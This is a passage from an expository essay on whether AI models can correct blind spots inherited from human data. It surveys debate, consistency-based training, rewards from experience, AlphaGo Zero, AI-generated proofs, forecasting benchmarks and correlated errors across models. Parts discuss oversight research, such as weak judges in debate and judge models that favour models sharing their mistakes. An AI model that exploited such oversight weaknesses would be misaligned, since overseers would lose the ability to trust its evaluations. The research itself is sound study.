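*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using judges of different quality to train a model, so that it learns how answers should vary with the quality of the judge. The trained model then answers as if for an ideal judge, although no such judge was used in training. The method assumes that the differences between poor judges and good ones point towards the truth. If careless and careful judges share a misconception, the model has no difference to extrapolate from on that question.

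Judges might also do better if they heard both sides. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges had not read. The debaters could quote from the stories, and a program verified the quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help.

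Debate assumes that a lie is easier to expose than to defend, and that the judges can check at least some of the evidence. In a world where people believe the Earth is flat, an AI arguing that it is round could point to the traveller's record of a shadow far to the north. It would have a better chance than with a bare assertion, but the judges would have to trust the record and follow the geometry. Weak judges may not benefit much. One of the four methods in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* trained the strong model to write criticisms that would help its teacher judge answers. It recovered no more than 23% of the gap on chat preferences, though the teacher was very small, with half a billion weights.

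### Rewarding consistency

Another approach uses no raters and instead rewards a model for judgements that fit together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) starts with a pretrained model and a set of claims that nobody has marked true or false. The method labels a few claims at random, then adds and revises labels one at a time, looking for a set in which the model can confidently predict each label from the others. It also penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Finally, the researchers train the model on the resulting labels.

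This method worked as well as training on the correct labels for school mathematics and common misconceptions. The model also guessed which of two blog posts a man had written with 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human annotators, so it could not have been merely simulating those annotators.

The method can only find a concept the model already uses to interpret the examples. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When the model wasn't told about this preference, it did no better than chance at picking the reader's favourites.

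The same limit applies to truth. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that debate and methods like this one all search for answers that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. They prove that this works when the pretrained model already closely approximates whatever produces the correct answers. A model that learned from flat-earthers would closely approximate flat-earthers, whose beliefs about the Earth might fit together very well.

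Canavan and colleagues tested several methods that rely on consistency, or that train a model on easy questions so that it might succeed on hard ones. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, pairs of solutions to mathematics problems and mentioned that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Adding stray punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. In another test, the task was to judge whether politicians' statements and similar claims were factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

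Labels that track what most people believe can be as consistent as labels that track what is true. Wen and colleagues' method found the truth about common misconceptions, perhaps because so many people have written corrections. If nobody has corrected a misconception, the method might settle on the popular belief, and developers without the correct answers would see only that the labels agreed with one another.

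## Checking beliefs against the world instead of against people

Raters, debates and consistency tests all compare a model's answers with what people or models already think. Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), want AI systems to learn from the results of their actions. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), their paper, imagines agents trained on human thought from different periods. An agent trained on thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of animism, the belief that things such as rivers and storms have spirits. One from 1,000 years ago might appeal to God, and one from 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics. Silver and Sutton argue that people got beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles to fit the results. They say an agent that can't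 do this will become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge, however sophisticated it is.

An expert who rates an AI agent's cake recipe usually does so before anyone has baked the cake. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement. They think it limits what the agent can learn, because the agent isn't rewarded for a recipe that is better than the expert realises. They propose grounded rewards, which depend on the consequences of an action. People can still supply these, for example by eating the cake and reporting whether they liked it. Others come from measurements, such as a user's resting heart rate or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

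Since no single measurement would suit every user, Silver and Sutton suggest training a second network to turn the user's goal into a reward. If someone wants to get fitter, it might combine their heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the combination. The agent then learns mostly from measurements, with a little human feedback about which ones matter.

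Some of the rewards they list, such as likes and sales, would not free an agent from human opinion. A company can sell more food supplements by repeating a popular myth about nutrition. They also suggest using measurements from a simulator to reward an agent that designs strong materials, but a simulator only calculates what its programmers' theory of materials implies.

A more basic difficulty is that a reward can correct a belief only if the belief affects the reward. People 5,000 years ago farmed, sailed and smelted copper, and they suffered when they got these things wrong. Many remained animists anyway, perhaps because believing in river spirits made little difference to how well they watered their fields. In Silver's flat-earth world, an agent rewarded for building houses could do excellent work without ever learning the Earth's shape, but an agent that had to navigate across oceans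 would soon make errors if it believed the Earth was flat.

### Learning Go without human games

Board games allow the clearest comparison between learning from people and learning from results. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It had learned first from games between strong human players and then by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), used no human games.

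AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network gave a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to explore about 1,600 continuations, which usually led to a better choice than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the choices made by this search, and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network made the next search better. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

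Part of that margin came from a better network design. To isolate the effect of human games, the researchers trained another network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. It correctly predicted about 54% of professionals' moves, compared with about 49% for AlphaGo Zero's network, but AlphaGo Zero was playing better than it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero's network was also better at predicting which of two professionals would win a game, although it had not trained on any human games.

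Go is an unusually favourable case. The rules determine exactly who has won, and a computer can play millions of games, whereas nobody can run 4.9 million trials of a drug.

Learning from results can also create new blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a leading Go program that learned mainly by playing itself. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, mostly by leading KataGo to misjudge groups of stones arranged in a ring. Human amateurs could beat the attacking program, and a strong player could learn its method and use it against KataGo. Self-play had not exposed the weakness because KataGo's opponent had the same weakness and had not learned to exploit it.

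### Proofs that went against expectation

In mathematics, a learner can check its work without acting in the physical world. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, even if experts expected a different result. Silver and Sutton count this kind of checking as experience. Their example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

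In 2026, AI systems began to prove results that contradicted what many mathematicians expected. One concerned the multiplication of matrices (grids of numbers), which takes up much of the computing behind modern AI. When two matrices each have *n* rows and *n* columns, the school method calculates each number in the answer by adding *n* products. The answer has *n*² numbers, so this takes *n*³ multiplications, and doubling *n* makes the work eight times as great.

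In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. As the computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams explains in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), a fast method for small matrices can also give a fast method for large ones. With Strassen's method, doubling *n* makes the work seven times as great. The exponent is the power of *n* that describes this growth:

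| Method or limit | Exponent | Growth in work when *n* doubles |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen's method, 1969 | about 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best method known in 2024 | about 2.37 | about 5.2 times |
| True limit, proved in 2026 | 2.25 | about 4.8 times |
| Limit that many researchers expected | 2 | 4 times |

The exponent cannot be below 2, because doubling *n* means writing down four times as many numbers in the answer. Andreas Maier, in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), notes that many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. They had no proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), opinions about the exponent were ultimately based on "a sense of how the world should be".

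In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that methods for multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, can get as close as anyone likes to an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November it published another, that no method can do better. According to iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the second proof shows that multiplying two grids with *n* rows and columns takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For grids with 10,000 rows and columns, that is 500 million, five times as many as there are numbers in the answer.

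Kasanmascheff outlines the argument in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. It starts with a different task, checking whether a list contains duplicates, which a computer can do by sorting the list and comparing neighbours. If a method of multiplying matrices had an exponent below 9/4, the checks on many separate lists could share so much work that they would take less than the known minimum, so no such method can exist.

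The limit on checking lists turned out to be important in itself. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it while reading the long paper. The model had proved that the number of basic logical operations needed to check a list of *n* items must grow faster than *n*. Researchers had been trying to prove such a limit since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced the result, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone there had realised its significance.

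**Integer multiplication** also went against expectation. The school method takes about *n*² steps to multiply two *n*-digit numbers, or a trillion steps for million-digit numbers. In 1971, Strassen and Arnold Schönhage conjectured that the best possible method takes about *n* log *n* steps, or roughly 20 million for numbers that long, ignoring constant factors. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that fast in 2019. Spektrum's *Die schnellste Art zu multiplizieren* wrongly said they had also proved that nothing faster was possible. OpenAI's October release included a method that takes very slightly fewer steps, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Harvey wrote in a note that month that researchers had widely believed *n* log *n* to be the limit.

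An earlier case came from geometry. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows hardly any faster than *n*. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found an arrangement with more such pairs than he thought possible. Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, reports that the number of pairs grew as *n* to a power only about 10⁻³⁸ above 1, which was still enough to refute the conjecture. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the power to about 1.014. The model used advanced ideas from algebraic number theory, which seems to have little to do with distances between points.

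These results show where premise 3 of the sceptical argument does not apply. The premise is that a learner cannot correct a distortion present in all its evidence. The expectation that the exponent was 2 was common in the literature, so a model that merely repeated informed opinion would have given 2 as its best guess. But the definition of matrix multiplication and the rules of proof do not depend on that expectation, so a learner that can reason from them has evidence free of the distortion.

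The flat-earth case would be harder, because mathematicians generally knew these questions were open. Many of the new results also agreed with expert opinion. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) describes the most celebrated of the October results as a major advance towards the Riemann hypothesis, which most mathematicians already believed. Still, if OpenAI had rewarded the model for giving the exponent experts found most plausible, the reward would have pushed the model away from 9/4.

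### Do checkable rewards teach anything new?

These proofs do not show how much of the model's ability came from checkable rewards. Training with such rewards might teach a model new abilities, or it might only make the model more reliable at things it learned from human text.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after this kind of training. They gave each model many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any succeeded. The trained models did better when allowed one attempt, but the original models usually solved more problems when allowed hundreds.

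Suppose the original model solves one problem on 10% of attempts and a harder one on 1%, while the trained model always solves the first and never solves the second. With one attempt at each, the trained model solves half the problems and the original solves 5.5% on average. With 256 attempts at each, the original almost certainly solves the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model still solves only the first. In this example, training made the model more dependable but also made it stop trying approaches that occasionally worked.

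*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that training can draw out existing abilities. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by 29.1 percentage points when the researchers rewarded correct answers, and by 21.4 points when they gave rewards at random. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they could only have made the model use skills it already had. But they did little for models from other families, so the result may reflect Qwen's earlier training more than checkable rewards in general.

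In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues objected to how Yue and colleagues counted successes. Answers in one popular mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once. When Wen and colleagues required the reasoning to be correct too, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model even with many attempts. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, so the result depends on how reliable that judge was.

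Other researchers argued that the training had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science and logic. The model improved most on the tasks it had originally been worst at. On some types of puzzle, the original model failed on every attempt and the trained model did well.

A test with invented skills avoids the question of what the model had read. Yuan, Chen and colleagues ran such a test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), using made-up rules for changing strings of letters, each with a meaningless name. They first taught a model each rule separately, then rewarded it for correctly applying two rules in a row. The model became better at applying three or more in a row, which it had not practised. Training it on examples of correct solutions did not have this effect.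 So rewards can teach a model to combine skills in new ways, at least when it already has the skills.

Even if training only makes a model more reliable, that can be enough for it to discover something new. A model that gets each step of a 50-step proof right 80% of the time completes the proof about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 98% a step, it succeeds on more than a third of attempts. In one sense the original model could already find the proof, but nobody would have seen it do so. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October release, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution took about three hours of computing on average. The resulting manuscripts covered 372 groups of related results.

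### Observation depends on theory

A proof checker cannot determine which of several consistent theories describes the universe. The physicist Matt Strassler, on Planet Musings (2026), imagines an AI that invents seven new theories of quantum gravity. He points out that only experiments could show whether any of them is right. Silver and Sutton would agree, but human ideas influence experiments too.

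Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that a surprising experimental result shows that something in the experimenter's assumptions is wrong, but not which part. He described a visitor to a laboratory who sees a person watching a spot of light move along a scale as an iron bar swings. When the visitor asks what the person is doing, the answer is "measuring the electrical resistance of a coil". To get from the moving spot to the resistance, the experimenter has to rely on theories of electricity, magnetism and light, so an error in any of them could explain a surprising result.

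In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the idea from physics to all our beliefs. He argued that a person can keep any belief despite any observation if they change enough other beliefs.

Norwood Russell Hanson argued in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) that theory affects what people see. He imagined Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Brahe, who thinks the Earth stands still, sees the Sun rise. Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a stationary Sun. A camera beside them would record the same picture whichever of them was right. To settle their disagreement, they would need other observations that their theories predict differently.

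When a measurement is unexpected, physicists have to decide whether to trust their theories or their instruments, and experience alone doesn't tell them which. In 2011, particles called neutrinos, sent from Switzerland to the OPERA experiment in Italy, seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Most physicists suspected the equipment, and the team later found a loose fibre-optic cable. In the 1960s, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson also suspected their equipment when a radio antenna in New Jersey produced a faint, constant hiss. They removed some pigeons and cleaned out the droppings, but the hiss remained because it came from radiation left over from the early universe.

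An AI that runs its own experiments will face the same choice, and what it learned from people will influence its decision. Suppose a model from the flat-earth world starts with odds of a million to one against a round Earth. It then gets a measurement that is ten times as likely if the Earth is round as if it is flat. The odds against fall to 100,000 to one. After six independent measurements of this kind the odds are even, and after nine they are 1,000 to one in favour, so the inherited belief delays the correct conclusion but does not prevent it.

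This fails if the measurements share an error, as the travellers' estimates did when they used copied rods. The model must also have given the true theory some probability to begin with, which it cannot do for a theory nobody has conceived. It would first have to generate the theory, and a surprising result can show that a new theory is needed without showing what it is.

### Who chooses the tests

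People also decide what the checks test. In mathematics, they choose the axioms. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms most mathematicians use, so no proof checker using those axioms can settle it. Few results that matter outside the study of infinity depend on such choices.

A more practical problem is that the statement Lean checks may differ from the result people announce, as Mowshowitz warns in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. For example, the Lean version of the limit on matrix multiplication covers methods that use no division, while the paper's theorem allows division. The choice of what to count also matters. The exponent describes how the number of operations grows for very large matrices, but Mowshowitz notes that nobody has found a case where the new method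 is faster in practice. A hardware engineer might have asked a different question and got a different answer, and both could be objectively true.

Choosing the wrong measure can create a blind spot. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, which anyone could check against the bills. But hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the program underestimated their needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers found the problem by comparing the program's predictions with the number of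 chronic illnesses each patient had. Checking more bills would not have revealed it, because the program predicted costs accurately.

Someone also has to decide which questions are worth asking. In *The Shape of the Ask* (2026), John Rust argues that the world contains far more than any mind can take in, and that children learn what to pay attention to from other people. If he is right, an agent with plenty of experience but no human guidance might not know where to look. A model that learned from people would have that guidance but would probably also neglect what they neglect. Mowshowitz suggests that the main obstacle to a new mathematical result is often that nobody has asked a model the right question. After OpenAI announced that its Astra model had proved the existence of a long-sought kind of mathematical group, two models that were already public proved it too.

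AI systems are getting better at making some of these choices. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models choose experiments in AI research. On eight open-ended tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. The researchers compared it with the best attempt on each task from a pool of 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, and models' efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. This suggests that deciding what to try next is not a uniquely human skill. But people chose the tasks and the measures of success, and experiments in AI research can give clear results within hours.

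Many important questions have no such test. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A model can therefore become much better at mathematics than the people it learned from and still repeat their opinions about how to run a school, where results take years to appear and people disagree about which ones to measure.

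## Finding blind spots by comparing a model with outcomes, other models and other people

Developers usually look for a model's weaknesses with tests written by people, who may share the model's blind spots. In Silver's flat-earth world, an astronomy exam would count "round" as a wrong answer. More often, the exam would leave out the question that matters. Sociologists who saw housework as part of nature had no reason to ask how many hours it took, so a model could have scored 100% on an exam they wrote without knowing the answer to that question.

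To find a model's blind spots, researchers need to compare its answers with something other than the test writers' beliefs. They can check its predictions against events that nobody could have known about in advance, look for contradictions, compare its answers with those of other models, search for confident mistakes, or recruit judges with different life experiences.

### Questions a model declines to answer

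A gap in a model's knowledge is easy to find if the model answers "I don't know". Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they do so with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. It takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the share that received a wrong answer instead of "I don't know". *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, published a month earlier, gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

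Of every 100 of these questions that GPT-6.2 Astra cannot answer correctly, it would answer 59 wrongly and decline 41. Argon would answer 4 wrongly and decline 96, so its users would usually know when to look elsewhere. This rate of wrong answers does not measure how many questions a model can answer correctly, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

This test exposes most of the 59 wrong answers, so they are not blind spots, and neither are the admissions of ignorance. Confident answers are more worrying when nobody has thought to test the question or when the answer key is wrong too.

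### Outcomes that nobody knew in advance

A model may have read the questions and answers of a published exam. But as *WorldCup Arena* (2026) points out, the result of a future football match doesn't exist yet when someone asks for a forecast. The result also doesn't depend on what the question's writer expected. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading models forecast all 104 matches. They report that models can differ in how well their confidence matches the results even when their predictions are the same.

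BrainBench was an early test of this kind. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues paired the abstracts of recent papers with versions that had altered findings. Neuroscientists tried to pick the originals. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) explains that the researchers took a language model's choice to be the version whose words it gave a higher probability. The models were right about 81% of the time and the neuroscientists about 63%.

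*Beyond Human-Like Processing* also found that models trained on scientific text written backwards did very well on BrainBench, so a model could succeed without reading anything like a scientist does. The test had another weakness as a way to find blind spots, because all the correct answers came from published papers and a model could benefit from knowing which results journals tend to publish.

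Studies registered in advance reduce this problem. Economists often publish a plan for a trial before they know the results. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave such plans to models without web access and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The results became public only after the models' training data ended. Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations. If children's test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a teaching programme raises them by 1 point, the effect is 0.1.

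The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions about 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result, or about half a point in the example. Using the average effect from the other papers as the forecast gave a typical error of 0.082. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges did so about that often. They were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

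A few papers accounted for most of the models' squared error. Such papers are a good place to look for a blind spot, which shows up as a pattern in the mistakes. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes an earlier example, a 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments on Americans. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the average effects, and did similarly well on unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data. They were much worse for differences in effects by gender or ethnicity, and for experiments in everyday settings. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that another group found weaknesses involving gender, ethnicity and social norms when models predicted field experiments in economics. A model could predict how people respond on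 average and still miss how the response depends on their position in society.

Results in the natural sciences seem to be harder to predict. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology for *SciPredict*. Fifteen models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. The experts were much better at judging which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they considered least predictable without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of how predictable they rated a question.

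The experts were therefore less confident where they were more likely to be wrong, which was not true of the models. Giving the models background facts chosen by experts raised their accuracy by about three percentage points. When the models supplied their own background facts, accuracy often fell, which suggests that they did not identify the information they lacked. The newer models in Vivalt's study estimated their own uncertainty better, but most of the effects they had to predict were small, so this result may not apply to chemistry.

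#### Forecasts that copy people

A model can also predict outcomes well by copying people who predict them well. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. The institute warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection more strongly, though the company has an interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

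Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price reflects their combined opinion. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, compared the entrants with the market prices they had received with the questions. By 11 August, 442 entrants had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it by more than chance could explain. A system that merely repeated the price would have ranked very high without adding anything to what people already knew.

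Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoided this in its spring 2026 tournament by hiding its professional forecasters' predictions from the AI systems. The ten professionals still scored 1.25 points per question higher than the ten best systems. That is roughly the gap if the professionals gave 60% to something that then happened and the AI team gave it 59%. The lead was too small to distinguish from luck. A year earlier it was 20 points, equivalent to 60% against 49%.

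Outcomes can expose a falsehood that everyone believes if it leads to a wrong prediction. They can also reveal facts that nobody wrote down and show that an answer human judges rejected was right. They help less when people lack a concept. A medieval physician could have recorded that his forecasts of who would fall ill kept failing, but he would not have learned about bacteria from those failures. People also decide which outcomes to record. A trial that measures only household income will not show that a programme doubled the hours women spent on unpaid work.

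### Contradictions between a model's answers

When outcomes are years away, researchers can still check whether a model's answers could all be true. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr developed this method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) for tasks where people cannot judge the answers themselves. In their tests, a chess program gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that some sporting records would get worse over time, which is impossible. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's criminal record.

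Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten rules of probability into tests. One rule is that the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. They measured violations by how much money someone could make from them. Suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, and is willing to bet at those odds. Someone could sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the Democrats win and the other if the Republicans do. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

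More consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately. For some of the rules, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9, which makes consistency useful as an early warning of poor forecasts. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions whose answers nobody will know until 2028.

Making a model consistent does not necessarily make it right. Suppose it gives a 90% chance of rain tomorrow and a 30% chance that the day will be dry. At least one of these is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Lowering the second figure to 10% removes the contradiction, but if the day turns out dry, it also raises the squared error of that forecast from 0.49 to 0.81.

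Paleka and colleagues had this problem when they built a system that corrected a model's forecasts to satisfy some of the rules. The forecasts did not become more accurate or more consistent with the other rules. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by training a second model to read the reasoning behind each forecast before reconciling the forecasts. This removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency and reduced the average squared error by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the error fell by only 2.7%. When they simply asked a language model to reconcile the forecasts, it removed every contradiction, but the error rose by 4%.

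A false theory passes these tests if it is complete enough. A model from the flat-earth world could give a 99% chance that the Earth is flat and a 1% chance that it is not. It could also give a 99% chance that a one-metre pole far to the north casts a 63-centimetre shadow, as a flat Earth implies. These probabilities would satisfy every rule, and only someone who went there and measured a 73-centimetre shadow could show that the model was wrong.

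Contradictions can expose a falsehood when the model has also learned part of the truth. If a model wrote in essays that the Earth is flat but predicted shadows with the geometry of a sphere, someone who asked about both could catch the conflict. But they would need to know how the two are related, and test writers who had never considered a round Earth would probably not think to compare the answers. If the model lacks a fact or a concept, its other answers may have nothing to contradict.

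### Do other models make the same mistakes?

Another method is to ask models from different developers the same question and investigate when they disagree. This works well if the models make independent errors, but several large studies have found that they don't.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one collection, where each question had three wrong options, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection, where most questions had nine wrong options, they chose the same one 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

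When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company, but some pairs from different companies also agreed often. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed.

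Some of this similarity may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer will give it and be marked wrong, and this will happen more often to better models. When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the people who wrote the key may have made a mistake. Wrong keys probably don't explain all of the similarity, because the same pattern appeared when models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, a task without a multiple-choice key.

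Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that accurate models agree often just because they are usually right. They started from an earlier measure:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If the observed agreement is 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this score to account for which wrong answers the models gave and the probabilities the models assigned to them. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

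This is a problem for developers who use one model to judge another. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%. Judges generally favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

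#### What agreement is worth

Shared errors make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 64% of questions and they will agree on a wrong answer on about 1.3%, so an answer they agree on is wrong about 2% of the time. Now suppose they tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are wrong on 14%, and they pick the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. Both are then right on 74% of questions and agree on a wrong answer on 8.4%, so an answer they agree on is wrong about 10% of the time.

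Adding more models helps surprisingly little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough estimates of quantities and found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models. As with the travellers who estimated the height of a tower, averaging cannot remove the part of the error that the sources share. The number of independent estimates that *n* correlated ones are worth is:

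*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 30 estimates and a correlation of 0.591, this gives 30/18.1, or about 1.65. Thirty different models were worth less than two independent ones.

Even these correlations can understate how often all the models fail together, because they compare only two models at a time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. From the correlations between pairs, Chen expected all the models to fail on about 2.3% of the problems, but they all failed on 5.2%. That was only 17 problems, so the exact figure is uncertain, but no vote among the models could have answered any of those 17 correctly.

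Disagreement between models is still useful as a warning. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among 15 models was wrong on 15.7% of questions, but all 15 were wrong on only 1.6%. So in about nine out of ten cases where the vote was wrong, at least one model had the right answer. A lawyer who checked every question on which the models disagreed would have found those mistakes, but would also have checked many correct answers.

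Models may resemble each other in the ideas they suggest as well as the mistakes they make. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models open-ended tasks, such as writing a metaphor about time, and measured how similar their answers were. Two unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2 on this measure, but different models' answers to the same request scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. Answers from DeepSeek-V3, made by a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, so training in different countries had not made them very different. Jiang and colleagues suggest developers may be training on similar data or on text written by one another's models.

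Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request will score high on similarity even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, a threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of similarity. Neither group collected human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether people's answers would have been more varied. But Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river. The other comparisons included a pickpocket and a glacier, so asking models for more variety might bring out ideas they rarely offer.

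Comparing models can expose a falsehood or an omission that affects only some of their training corpora. A model trained only on text from before 1931, for instance, could show which beliefs have changed since then. The method fails when every corpus contains the same falsehood or lacks the same fact or concept. It also fails when all the developers hire raters who reject the same truth.

### Searching for confident mistakes

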